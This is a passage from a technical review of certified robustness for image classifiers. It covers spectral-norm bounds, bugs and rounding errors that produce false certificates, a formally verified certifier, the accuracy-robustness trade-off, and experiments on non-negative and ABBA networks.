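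Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of M from above. It replaces M with MᵀM and repeats this on the result, squaring the spectral norm at each step. After n steps, the estimate is the Frobenius norm of the final matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), with n further square roots to undo the squaring. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so stopping early still gives a valid upper bound, though a looser one.

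The table shows both methods on diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, with power iteration starting from (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration underestimates the norm of each of 20 layers by 1%, the product of the norms is about 18% too low and the certified radii are about 22% too large. A non-negative network avoids this compounding when its bound is the norm of the product of its weight matrices, but the tester still has to use an upper bound on that norm.

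The Gram steps are necessary in practice. On Murray's networks, the Frobenius norm alone overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over all layers, the overestimate was a factor of ten thousand to ten billion, which would leave no useful certificates.

### Errors in the GloRo code

A correct proof doesn't guarantee a correct program. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the published GloRo code issue false certificates.

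The first involves power iteration. The program divides the vector by its length after each step to keep it at length 1, and adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are very small, the length can be far below 10⁻⁹. The vector then shrinks at every step, and so does the estimated norm.

To exploit this error, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.45%, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant barely changed, but the program's estimate became far too small. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Attacks within that budget found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified, out of 10,000 in the test set, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about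 13%.

The second error affects ties. The program should compare the predicted class with every other class, but it skips any class with the same score. If all the scores are equal, no classes remain to compare, and the program certifies the prediction at every ε even though the image lies on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

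The third comes from floating-point rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the program rounds the Lipschitz bound to zero and certifies everything.

An attacker has to choose the weights or the inputs to exploit these errors. The errors had little effect on networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally. On three such networks, the GloRo code's certified accuracy was at most 0.22 points higher than that of a certifier without the errors. The errors therefore probably did not greatly inflate the published GloRo results, though the comparison covers only dense networks. The danger is greater for someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on the program to check it.

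### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues reported the first two errors to the GloRo developers and wrote a new certifier that avoids all three. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The specification is that if the program certifies an output at ε, then for any input that produces that output, all inputs within ℓ2 distance ε get the same class.

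The program first computes a bound for each pair of classes, using Gram iteration for the norms and exact fractions for the arithmetic. To keep the fractions short, it cuts matrix entries to 16 decimal places, then adds a bound on the resulting error to its estimate. It computes square roots with Heron's method, starting at or above the true root, so no estimate falls below it. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, including that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

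The table compares the certified accuracy from this program with that from the GloRo code for the same networks.

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | GloRo code | Verified certifier | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.41% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.57% | 79.54% | about 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.17% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

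The verified certifier therefore loses almost no certified accuracy, and it takes about 8 milliseconds per output once it has the bounds. Its main drawbacks are the time needed to compute the bounds and the restriction to dense ReLU networks without biases. That restriction matters most on CIFAR-10, where dense networks perform poorly. Tobler and colleagues cite an unverified certified accuracy of 78.1% for a more advanced design at the same budget. The certifier also multiplies the norms of separate layers, so a non-negative network would lose the benefit of its tighter bound.

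Murray later removed most of the computing time by running the matrix products of Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proved limit on the rounding error. The bounds for the CIFAR-10 network then took 19.5 seconds to compute and agreed with the exact calculation to about ten significant digits. He has a machine-checked proof of the method, but not of the Python program that implements it.

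### Rounding inside the network

Using exact fractions in the certifier doesn't remove rounding errors from the network itself. The proof assumes the network computes with real numbers, but the deployed network usually rounds each result to 32 bits, or about seven significant digits. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) had already used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and of one neural network. Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, so their margin might have been large enough to cover such errors.

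Murray found false certificates for the three networks in the table. In each case, the 32-bit network classified two inputs differently, although the verified certifier had certified one of them at a radius that included the other. The radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. He found no false certificates when he searched around the certified test images at the normal budgets, using only images with whole-number pixel levels.

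He then altered the weights to make rounding matter. In the MNIST network, he added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect. With real numbers, the two changes almost cancel. But in 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so subtracting the large values leaves substantial errors in the scores. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the Lipschitz bounds didn't change because they don't depend on biases. The certifier's method still certified 9,549 test images at a budget of 0.3, but Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. These counts are minimums because his search could have missed others.

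No larger Lipschitz bound would repair this, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. Murray's repair is to calculate the largest possible rounding error and subtract it from the margin. The error can occur both at the original image and at the changed one, so the condition for each rival class becomes

margin − Lᵢⱼ × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ and E₂ limit the error in the margin at the original image and at any image within ε of it. His certifier rejected every false certificate that he had found.

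The repair lowered certified accuracy by 0.2 points on MNIST and 1.1 points on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it cut the figure from 35.95% to 16.96%. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic, and measuring how far the 32-bit values differed, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because the allowance for rounding grows with the length of the input vector, while the margin required by the Lipschitz bound grows with ε. CIFAR-10 inputs, including the allowance for ε, were about 207 times as long as ε. A network with the same hidden layers, trained on handwritten characters, had a ratio of 35 and lost only 1.2 percentage points of its certificates.

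Allowing for rounding errors removed no certificates with 64-bit arithmetic, but Murray's method certified nothing with 16-bit arithmetic. The calculated limits on 16-bit rounding errors are too large to be useful, so this result doesn't show that 16-bit networks are easy to attack.

Low-precision arithmetic is a particular concern for large networks, where it saves time and memory. Hu and colleagues use it to train LipNeXt and approximate the matrix exponential in each weight update with the first few terms of an infinite series, so the weight matrices drift slightly from orthogonality. For the smallest updates, one step in exact arithmetic can stretch a vector by at most about one part in five million. After each pass through the training images, Hu and colleagues remove the accumulated drift by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Rounding errors remain, and Brau and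 colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process, not just in the final certification step. A tester could check the saved matrices with Gram iteration, which would detect any norm above 1 but not rounding errors during prediction. Murray's certifier covers only dense ReLU networks, so it can't be used to determine whether those errors affect LipNeXt's certificates.

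## How is the trade-off between accuracy and robustness reported?

Training a network to have larger certified radii usually lowers its clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained the same one-billion-parameter LipNeXt design on ImageNet for two ℓ2 budgets. Clean accuracy was 55.9% for the network trained for ε = 36/255 and 40.2% for the one trained for ε = 1. Researchers report this trade-off as a curve, a table, a scatter plot or a single number.

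A curve shows how one network's accuracy falls from its clean accuracy as the budget ε grows from 0. With Lipschitz certificates, drawing the whole curve takes one pass through the test set, because each correctly classified image counts toward accuracy at every budget below its certified radius. Curves can also be measured with attacks. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* plots the error of several MNIST networks against the size of the adversarial change. At a size of 5, equilibrium networks with a limited Lipschitz constant misclassified about 15% of images, while the other networks misclassified 50–60%. The limit made little difference to clean accuracy.

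A table gives the curve's value at a few commonly used budgets. The table makes papers easy to compare, but leaves out the values between and beyond those budgets.

A scatter plot can show the trade-off, with clean accuracy on one axis, robust accuracy at a single ε on the other, and one point per trained network. If a designer trains the same architecture with many settings, the points that no other point beats on both measures form a Pareto front. The front shows how much clean accuracy falls as robustness rises, but only at the chosen ε.

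The equilibrium-network tests also include a plot of clean error against a measured lower bound on each network's Lipschitz constant. Dividing a network's scores by ten would make it look ten times less sensitive without changing any prediction, so the plot is a fair comparison only if the networks' scores have similar scales. The curve of error against the size of the change to the image doesn't have this problem.

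### One-number summaries

The average certified radius counts each correctly classified image at its certified radius and each misclassified image as zero. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, with radii of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and misclassifies a fifth with a radius of 0.5. The average is 1.4/5 = 0.28. The average certified radius equals the area under the network's curve of certified accuracy against ε.

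*Pay attention to your loss* proposes a stricter summary, mean certifiable robustness, which subtracts the radii of misclassified images because a confident mistake is worse than a less confident one. In its example, the mean certifiable robustness is (1.4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.18.

A poor classifier can score higher than a better one on both averages. A network that certifies every image at a radius of 0.15 has an average certified radius of 0.15. A network that certifies a fifth of the images at a radius of 1 and misclassifies the rest has an average of 0.20, but its certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 (about 0.141) is only 20%, compared with 100% for the first network.

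The same problem occurs with real networks. Hu and colleagues list these CIFAR-10 scores for two 1-Lipschitz networks, named after their layers:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 60.2% |
| SLL X-Large | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 60.2% |

The last column is the average height of the curve made by joining the four scores with straight lines. For AOL this is (71.6/2 + 64.0 + 56.4 + 49.0/2)/3, and SLL has exactly the same average. But the curves cross, at a budget of about 55/255 if the straight lines are accurate. SLL is better if clean images or very small changes matter most, and AOL is better if larger changes do. The average also depends on where the range stops. AOL is 1.9 points ahead at 108/255, so a slightly wider range would probably give it the higher average.

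The leads of 0.8 points at 36/255 and 0.7 points at 72/255 could be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, each score has a 95% margin of error of about one point, and using the same images for both networks makes the comparison only somewhat more precise. The differences at the two ends are more convincing.

Even those differences don't show that one type of layer is better. The networks come from different papers and differ in size, with 136 million parameters for AOL and 236 million for SLL. They may also differ in the training loss, which can greatly change the balance between accuracy and robustness.

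### The settings that control the trade-off

The most visible setting is the target Lipschitz bound. Researchers testing non-negative networks and equilibrium networks train one network per target and compare the results. However, the target alone does not determine the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because dividing all the scores by a constant lowers the bound without changing any prediction or certified radius.

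The target has an effect in practice because the training loss has a scale of its own. For two classes, let f be the network's score and y the true class, written as +1 or −1, so that y·f is positive when the prediction is correct. The cross-entropy loss with temperature τ is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f)).

Multiplying the scores by τ has the same effect as setting the temperature to τ, so training with a Lipschitz bound of 10 and a temperature of 1 is equivalent to training with a bound of 1 and a temperature of 10. Tightening the bound without changing the loss in effect lowers the temperature.

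The temperature determines how training divides its effort between correcting mistakes and enlarging margins. Compare an image with y·f = −0.3, which the network gets wrong, and one with y·f = 0.3, which it gets right. The loss pushes the score of the misclassified image exp(0.3τ) times as hard. At τ = 1 this factor is only 1.35, so training spends almost as much effort on images that are already correct. At τ = 20 the factor is about 400, and training concentrates on the mistakes. (Many programs divide the scores by the temperature instead of multiplying, which reverses the direction of this setting.)

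Another setting is the offset, which the loss subtracts from the true class's score so that this score has to exceed every other class's score by at least that amount. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) usually sets it to 1/4. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 1/4 gives a certified radius of 0.25/√2 = 0.177, or about 45/255, slightly more than the common budget of 36/255.

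The hinge loss, max(0, m − y·f), stops pushing once the score reaches a chosen margin m. The HKR loss, which Serrurier and colleagues designed for 1-Lipschitz networks, combines it with a term that always rewards larger margins:

−y · f + α · max(0, m − y · f).

During training, an image that has already reached the margin m has weight 1, and any other image has weight 1 + α. With α = 10, an image short of the margin counts 11 times as much as one that has reached it. With α = 0, all images count equally, and training maximises the average margin, including the negative margins of misclassified images.

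| Setting | For clean accuracy | For larger certified radii |
|---|---|---|
| Target Lipschitz bound, with the loss unchanged | Higher | Lower |
| Temperature τ, as a multiplier | Higher | Lower |
| Offset, or hinge margin m | Smaller | Larger |
| Weight α of the hinge term | Higher | Lower |

These tendencies hold only within a useful range. For example, too high a temperature leads to overfitting and lowers clean accuracy on new images as well.

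Designers of other certified networks use similar settings. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, train networks for certificates based on interval bounds. One version of their loss is

(1 − α) · (loss on an adversarial example) + α · (upper bound on the worst possible loss).

Here, a higher α makes the network easier to certify with simple methods but lowers its clean accuracy. De Palma and colleagues found that approximating the true worst-case loss more closely did not necessarily give a better trade-off, so they recommend tuning α based on the results it produces.

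### Does the loss or the constraint set the trade-off?

*Pay attention to your loss* attributes the low clean accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss, whereas many researchers have blamed the Lipschitz constraint. The constraint doesn't restrict the decision boundary, and in the paper's experiments a 1-Lipschitz network learned randomly assigned labels for CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy. Random labels have no pattern, so the network had to memorise them, which requires a very complicated boundary.

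On this account, 1-Lipschitz networks often performed poorly because researchers kept the default temperature of 1. An unconstrained network can compensate for a low temperature by enlarging its weights until its output scores are as large as the loss requires, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. With better settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without common training aids such as residual connections and batch normalisation.

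The two ends of the trade-off for two classes also follow from this argument. The accurate end is a classifier whose score is the signed distance to the decision boundary of the most accurate possible classifier, with the sign giving the class. No other classifier with the same accuracy has better certificates. The robust end is the classifier with the highest mean certifiable robustness, which training approaches as the temperature falls towards zero. This classifier can be almost as inaccurate as guessing, even when the two classes don't overlap. Between these ends, small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different temperatures, hinge margins and HKR weights formed a Pareto front of clean against robust accuracy.

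Prach and Lampert provide strong evidence that the choice of loss matters. Their 1-Lipschitz architecture reached a clean accuracy of 93.2% with one loss and a certified accuracy of 61.7% at 36/255 with another. The Lipschitz constraint therefore doesn't prevent high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Changing the loss moves a network along the trade-off front between accuracy and robustness, but changing the layers can shift the front itself. Hu and colleagues reused the training recipe from the LiResNet line of work, yet the smaller LipNeXt network beat LiResNet, an earlier design, by 0.5 to 3.0 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and at all three perturbation budgets. The theoretical result shows that a suitable 1-Lipschitz function exists, but not that a network of a given size will learn it from 50,000 images.

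### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

For some classification problems, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) describes one that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the class most of the time, and many weak features, whose averages differ only slightly between the two classes.

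Suppose one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time, while 1,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1, average 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. However, an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2 can shift every weak feature from one class's average to the other's, reducing the classifier's accuracy to less than 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the same attack, but any classifier that exceeds 95% has to rely on the weak features and is therefore vulnerable.

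Yang and colleagues reply that image datasets differ from the constructed problem, where the classes overlap and inputs from different classes can be arbitrarily close together. The impossibility result also needs an attack budget at least as large as the distance between the two averages. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, along with twice the typical attack budget. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

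| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Twice the typical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |

Any two of these images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so no attacker could turn them into the same picture. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this holds only after removing a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

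Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and also robust at r. For each class, this classifier computes the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class and divides it by r. It then predicts the class with the smallest result. An image of a cat has a result of 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. A change of size r can raise the result for "cat" to at most 1 and lower the others to no less than 1. The worst outcome is therefore a tie, and after any smaller change "cat" still has the smallest result.

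The separation between classes was measured only on finite sets of images, and unseen images from different classes could be closer together. The classifier in the proof is also defined using every possible member of each class, which requires knowing the correct labels in advance. The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists if the classes are separated, but not that anyone can train one.

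The measurements are also in the ℓ∞ norm, while most 1-Lipschitz networks use ℓ2 budgets. Since an ℓ2 distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance, the CIFAR-10 training images are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ2, but this bound is too small to settle the question, because robustness at 36/255 requires images with different labels to be 0.282 apart. Prach and Lampert, however, trained a 1-Lipschitz network that had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Two correctly certified images with different labels must then be at least 2 apart, since otherwise an image halfway between them would need two predictions. Overlapping classes therefore can't explain low certified accuracy at the customary budgets, at least on the training images.

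### A shortage of training data

The same network did much worse on test images, which suggests that the difficulty lies in generalising from a limited training set. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 93% on training images and 44% on test images. Dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off units during training, improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for some networks. On SVHN, it raised one network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%, so the original network had not reached the best possible trade-off.

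Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which robust classification is possible but needs far more data than ordinary classification. Each input has many large features, all +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign gives the class. The large features also determine the class, but only through an arbitrary table that assigns a class to each combination. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature and be right every time, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change to the input, so a robust classifier has to learn the table.

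With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, and on the rest the classifier does no better than chance, on average over the possible tables. Its average robust accuracy is therefore below 51% with any training method, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 shares some of this structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. A standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy after they removed the first 512 directions, which left only about 2% of the variation. A standard network reached only about 43% when they kept just the first 16, which hold about 72% of the variation. A robust classifier can't use patterns that are too faint to survive a small change,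 and many of the strongest patterns do little to identify the class.

They also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Adding computation without data helped much less. At this rate, raising certified accuracy from 62% to 92% would take six doublings, for a total of 3.2 million images, and probably more because the gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

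Larger networks help if there is enough training data. Without extra data, enlarging LipNeXt raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255. After Hu and colleagues added generated training images, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 by 0.9 points.

The trade-off is therefore real for a given architecture and training set, but there is little evidence that it is unavoidable for these image datasets at the usual perturbation budgets. Prach and Lampert point out that people are both accurate and robust on such images. The trade-off would become unavoidable at budgets large enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another.

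### What readers need to judge a comparison

Comparing two architectures requires training each with several settings, such as a range of temperatures or offsets, to see whether one trade-off curve lies above the other. With only one setting each, one network might score 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy, and the other 75% and 62%. The second architecture may still have the worse trade-off curve, with a setting that favors certified over clean accuracy. The paper also has to state whether the scores at different perturbation budgets ε come from one network, because choosing the best setting separately for each ε produces a higher curve of accuracy against ε than any single network can achieve.

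Repeated training runs show how much of a difference is due to luck. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the images, so two runs with the same settings give different networks. Hu and colleagues' comparison gives a single figure for each network and budget, with no spread across runs, so readers can't tell whether the AOL and SLL curves would cross in the same way after retraining. Pareto fronts are especially sensitive to luck because they keep only the best points. A team that trains 100 networks will tend to get a better-looking front than one that trains ten, even if both use the same method.

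Researchers should also choose their settings without looking at the test images. Suppose 20 settings all have a true certified accuracy of 60%. On a test set of 10,000 images, each measured score would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be about 0.9 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between AOL and SLL at 36/255. The actual bias would be smaller because all the networks are tested on the same images. Prach and Lampert avoid this bias by using short training runs and a separate validation set to choose the learning rate, the only setting they tune for their 1-Lipschitz networks. They then train the final network for longer and use the test images only to measure the result.

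## What did the tests of non-negative and ABBA networks find?

On four image datasets, ABBA networks classified unmodified images about as accurately as ordinary signed networks, and more accurately than networks with only non-negative weights. The evidence on how well they resist attacks is weaker. Neacșu and her co-authors have made stronger claims in some places than in others about how ABBA networks compare with other defences, and the summary of her thesis gives no accuracy under attack that would settle which claim is right. Older experiments show the benefits and limits of non-negative weights.

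### Non-negative weights and the softmax

Chorowski and Zurada trained networks with non-negative weights in 2015 to make them easier to interpret. According to Neacșu, they wanted hidden units that correspond to identifiable concepts. A unit that can only add evidence can't use one part of an object to cancel out another, so it tends to respond to a recognisable part.

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) tested non-negative weights as a defence. They used Chorowski and Zurada's proof that a non-negative network ending in a softmax has an equivalent network without the constraint.

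Requiring non-negative weights in the last layer doesn't restrict what a softmax network can predict, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a hidden unit with value h has weight 2 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". Adding 1 to both weights makes them 3 and 0. Both scores rise by h, so their difference is still 3h and the softmax returns the same probabilities. Repeating this for every hidden unit can make any signed last layer non-negative without changing a prediction. Non-negative weights in that layer therefore can't make a softmax network more robust by themselves.

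Fleshman and colleagues were mainly interested in malware, where there are only two classes and the attacker can add harmless bytes to a malicious program but can't easily remove the malicious ones. They reasoned that with non-negative weights, added content could only raise the malware score, and tested this on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes. The attack got 95.4% of malicious files past the standard network and 0.6% past the non-negative one. On unmodified files, the non-negative network was less accurate, at 89.4% compared with 94.1%. The malicious files that the standard network still caught had scores rounded to exactly 1, which left the attack no gradient to follow. Fleshman and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker could get around this by removing the final sigmoid, the function that squeezes a score to between 0 and 1.

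An attacker who changes a picture has no such restriction, because any pixel can become darker as well as brighter.

### Image classifiers with non-negative final layers

For images, Fleshman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid output for each class and divided the outputs by their sum to get probabilities. They first trained a standard softmax network, then retrained it with the sigmoid outputs and non-negative weights in the final fully connected layers. The convolutional layers kept signed weights, so the Lipschitz bound for non-negative networks doesn't apply and the design gives no robustness certificate.

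| Dataset | Network | Standard | Non-negative final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet | 56.6% | 56.3% |

The retrained networks lost at most 0.7 points of clean accuracy. Starting from a trained network helped keep accuracy high, since non-negative networks that Fleshman and colleagues trained from scratch were often less accurate.

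They then ran targeted attacks and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the chosen wrong class at least a set probability. The sigmoid outputs make a confident error hard to produce. If the true class has an output of 0.99 and the attacker raises the target class to 0.99 too, each has a probability of about 50% once the outputs are divided by their sum. To reach 90%, the attacker also has to push the true class down to 0.11, whereas with a softmax, continuing to raise the target's score is enough. Fleshman and colleagues expected non-negative weights to make lowering the true class's output harder, since the attacker would have to remove features from the picture. However, they compared standard networks with networks that had both non-negative weights and sigmoid outputs, so their results don't separate the two effects.

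The attacks were FGSM and an iterated gradient attack. Their success rate against the constrained networks fell to zero by a required probability of 30% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by 2% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. But the constrained networks were easier than the standard ones to fool into low-confidence errors. On CIFAR-100, FGSM succeeded on 93% of images and the iterated attack on 99%. Fleshman and colleagues suggest that the probabilities become almost equal under attack, so the wrong class's probability is only slightly higher than the others.

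A system could use this pattern to reject suspicious inputs. The constrained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 93.8% on clean images, and rejecting every prediction with confidence of 40% or less would have lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 points. However, stronger attacks can evade this check by producing confident errors. Fleshman and colleagues report that PGD and the C&W attack defeat their method. They also found no benefit against untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class, even with FGSM. Accuracy under attack counts every wrong prediction as an error regardless of confidence, so the method isn't a defence by that measure.

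The distance limit would make comparisons difficult in any case. On the three datasets of small images, an attack counted as a failure if the total size of its changes to pixel values (the ℓ1 norm) exceeded 60. Fleshman and colleagues chose this number by looking at attacked pictures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.08, more than seven times the customary limit of 36/255. If concentrated on 60 values, it could have a length of 7.7. They also applied the limit only after an attack had finished, so an attack that overshot counted as a failure even if a search confined to the limit would have found an error.

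To check for gradient masking, Fleshman and colleagues attacked the unconstrained network and tested the constrained one on the resulting images. Only 1.042% of these attacks succeeded, which they took as one sign that the constraint wasn't merely hiding the gradient. But PGD, which also takes repeated steps along the gradient, succeeded where the iterated attack had failed. Many of the iterated attack's failures must therefore have come from a poor search, not from a lack of adversarial examples.

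### Fully non-negative networks on muscle signals and music

A 2020 conference paper by Neacșu, Pesquet and Burileanu, listed on Neacșu's academic web page, *Ana Neacșu*, concerns the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in positively weighted networks. Her thesis summary gives figures for such networks recognising hand gestures from four sets of muscle recordings. For three of the sets, the input is only 64 numbers, eight measurements from each of eight sensors, so the exact projection is practical even though it is slow.

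The table gives the trained network's Lipschitz bound at three levels of clean accuracy, using the exact projection and the tightest constraint that Neacșu tried.

| Number of gestures | 75% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 13 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.96 |
| 53 | 2.53 | 2.74 | 3.88 |

Raising accuracy from 75% to 85% multiplied the bound by about 1.5 on three of the datasets and by almost 1.9 on the seven-gesture one. The choice of constraint mattered far more. For seven gestures at 95% accuracy with exact projections, the bound was 0.95 with the tightest constraint, 11.2 with another and 139,000 with the loosest. Approximate projections sometimes gave smaller bounds than exact ones. With 53 gestures and the tightest constraint, the approximate projection gave a bound of 1.22 at 65% accuracy and 1.80 at 70%, compared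 with 1.56 and 2.08 for the exact projection.

Neacșu also attacked the seven-gesture classifier. Her constrained network had a bound of 0.87 and a clean accuracy of 92.95%, almost seven points below the best conventionally trained network (99.78%). She compared it with that network and with a conventional one of about the same clean accuracy (92.99%). The second comparison shows whether any gain comes from the constraint or just from training a less accurate network. The attacks included FGSM, PGD, C&W and JSMA, which changes a few influential input values at a time. Neacșu concludes that the constrained network was more robust, but the summary gives neither the attack budgets nor the accuracies under attack.

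The summary does give results under attack for a related network that removes noise from piano recordings. This network uses complex numbers, and its weights are non-negative apart from rotations in the complex plane, so the norm of the product of its weight matrices is again a valid Lipschitz bound. Neacșu trained it with seven activations, each with and without the constraints, and measured in decibels how close the output was to the clean recording (higher is better).

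On ordinary noisy recordings, the constrained networks scored 0.8 to 2.4 decibels lower than the unconstrained ones. On attacked recordings, they scored 1.8 to 6.6 decibels higher with all seven activations. In the best case, the attack lowered the constrained network's score from 29.0 to 28.7 and the unconstrained network's from 30.2 to 22.1. The attack barely changed the recordings themselves, whose score before denoising fell only from 21.02 to 21.00.

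These are the clearest figures in the thesis summary for what this type of constraint does under attack. But they are for a denoiser, which has no decision boundary, so they don't translate into a classifier's accuracy under attack. Without the attack's name and budget, we also can't tell whether a stronger attack would have eliminated the difference.

### Clean accuracy of ABBA networks

Neacșu, Pesquet, Vasilescu and Burileanu published the ABBA study in the *SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science* in 2024, after Neacșu had presented it in her thesis. In their first experiment, they compared ABBA networks with fully non-negative networks and ordinary signed networks on unmodified images.

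| Dataset | Layers | ABBA | Fully non-negative | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dense | 98.33% | 94.95% | 98.35% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 98.70% | 93.27% | 98.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dense | 90.02% | 84.56% | 90.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 90.17% | 83.09% | 90.20% |
| RPS | Convolutional | 99.08% | 67.30% | 98.86% |
| CelebA | Convolutional | 90.21% | 61.04% | 90.17% |

ABBA and signed networks perform about equally well on every dataset. The differences amount to two or three test images each on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and about eight of the 19,962 images in the standard CelebA test set. The largest difference, 0.22 points on RPS, would be less than one image on the original test set of 372. In theory, an ABBA network can match a signed one, because every signed network has an ABBA version. The experiment shows that training with non-negative inner weights also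 finds networks this good. There was some reason to doubt this, because Fleshman and colleagues had trouble with training from scratch.

Fully non-negative networks trailed by 3 to 7 points on the two simpler datasets and by about 30 on RPS and CelebA. They also lost accuracy with convolutional layers, while the other two designs gained a little. A likely reason is that a kernel without negative weights can blur a picture but can't subtract neighbouring pixels, which is how an ordinary network detects edges. Digits and clothes sit in the middle of the frame, so a network can do fairly well by adding up brightness in the right places. Hands and faces vary more in position and lighting. Poor training may also account for some of the gap, and the results in the table aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

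The comparison is weaker evidence about networks with one-signed weights in general. ReLU networks with non-positive weights might have done better because their outputs can level off, though they are also monotone.

The signed networks were also small. Their best MNIST accuracy, 98.68%, is below the 99.2% that Fleshman and colleagues got from a standard LeNet, a convolutional design from the 1990s. Neacșu claims excellent performance only "for small models". She describes training under different Lipschitz limits as a separate, later experiment, so the accuracies in the table probably come from ABBA networks trained without a Lipschitz limit. A robust ABBA network may well have lower clean accuracy, as the constrained gesture classifier did.

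### The defences in the comparison

In the later experiments, Neacșu trained ABBA networks with several Lipschitz bounds, attacked them, and compared them with adversarial training, TRADES and Deel-Lip.

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem. In the form that Madry and colleagues made standard, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over the training images of

max L(F_θ(x + δ), y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

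where L is the loss and y the true class. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the designer's.

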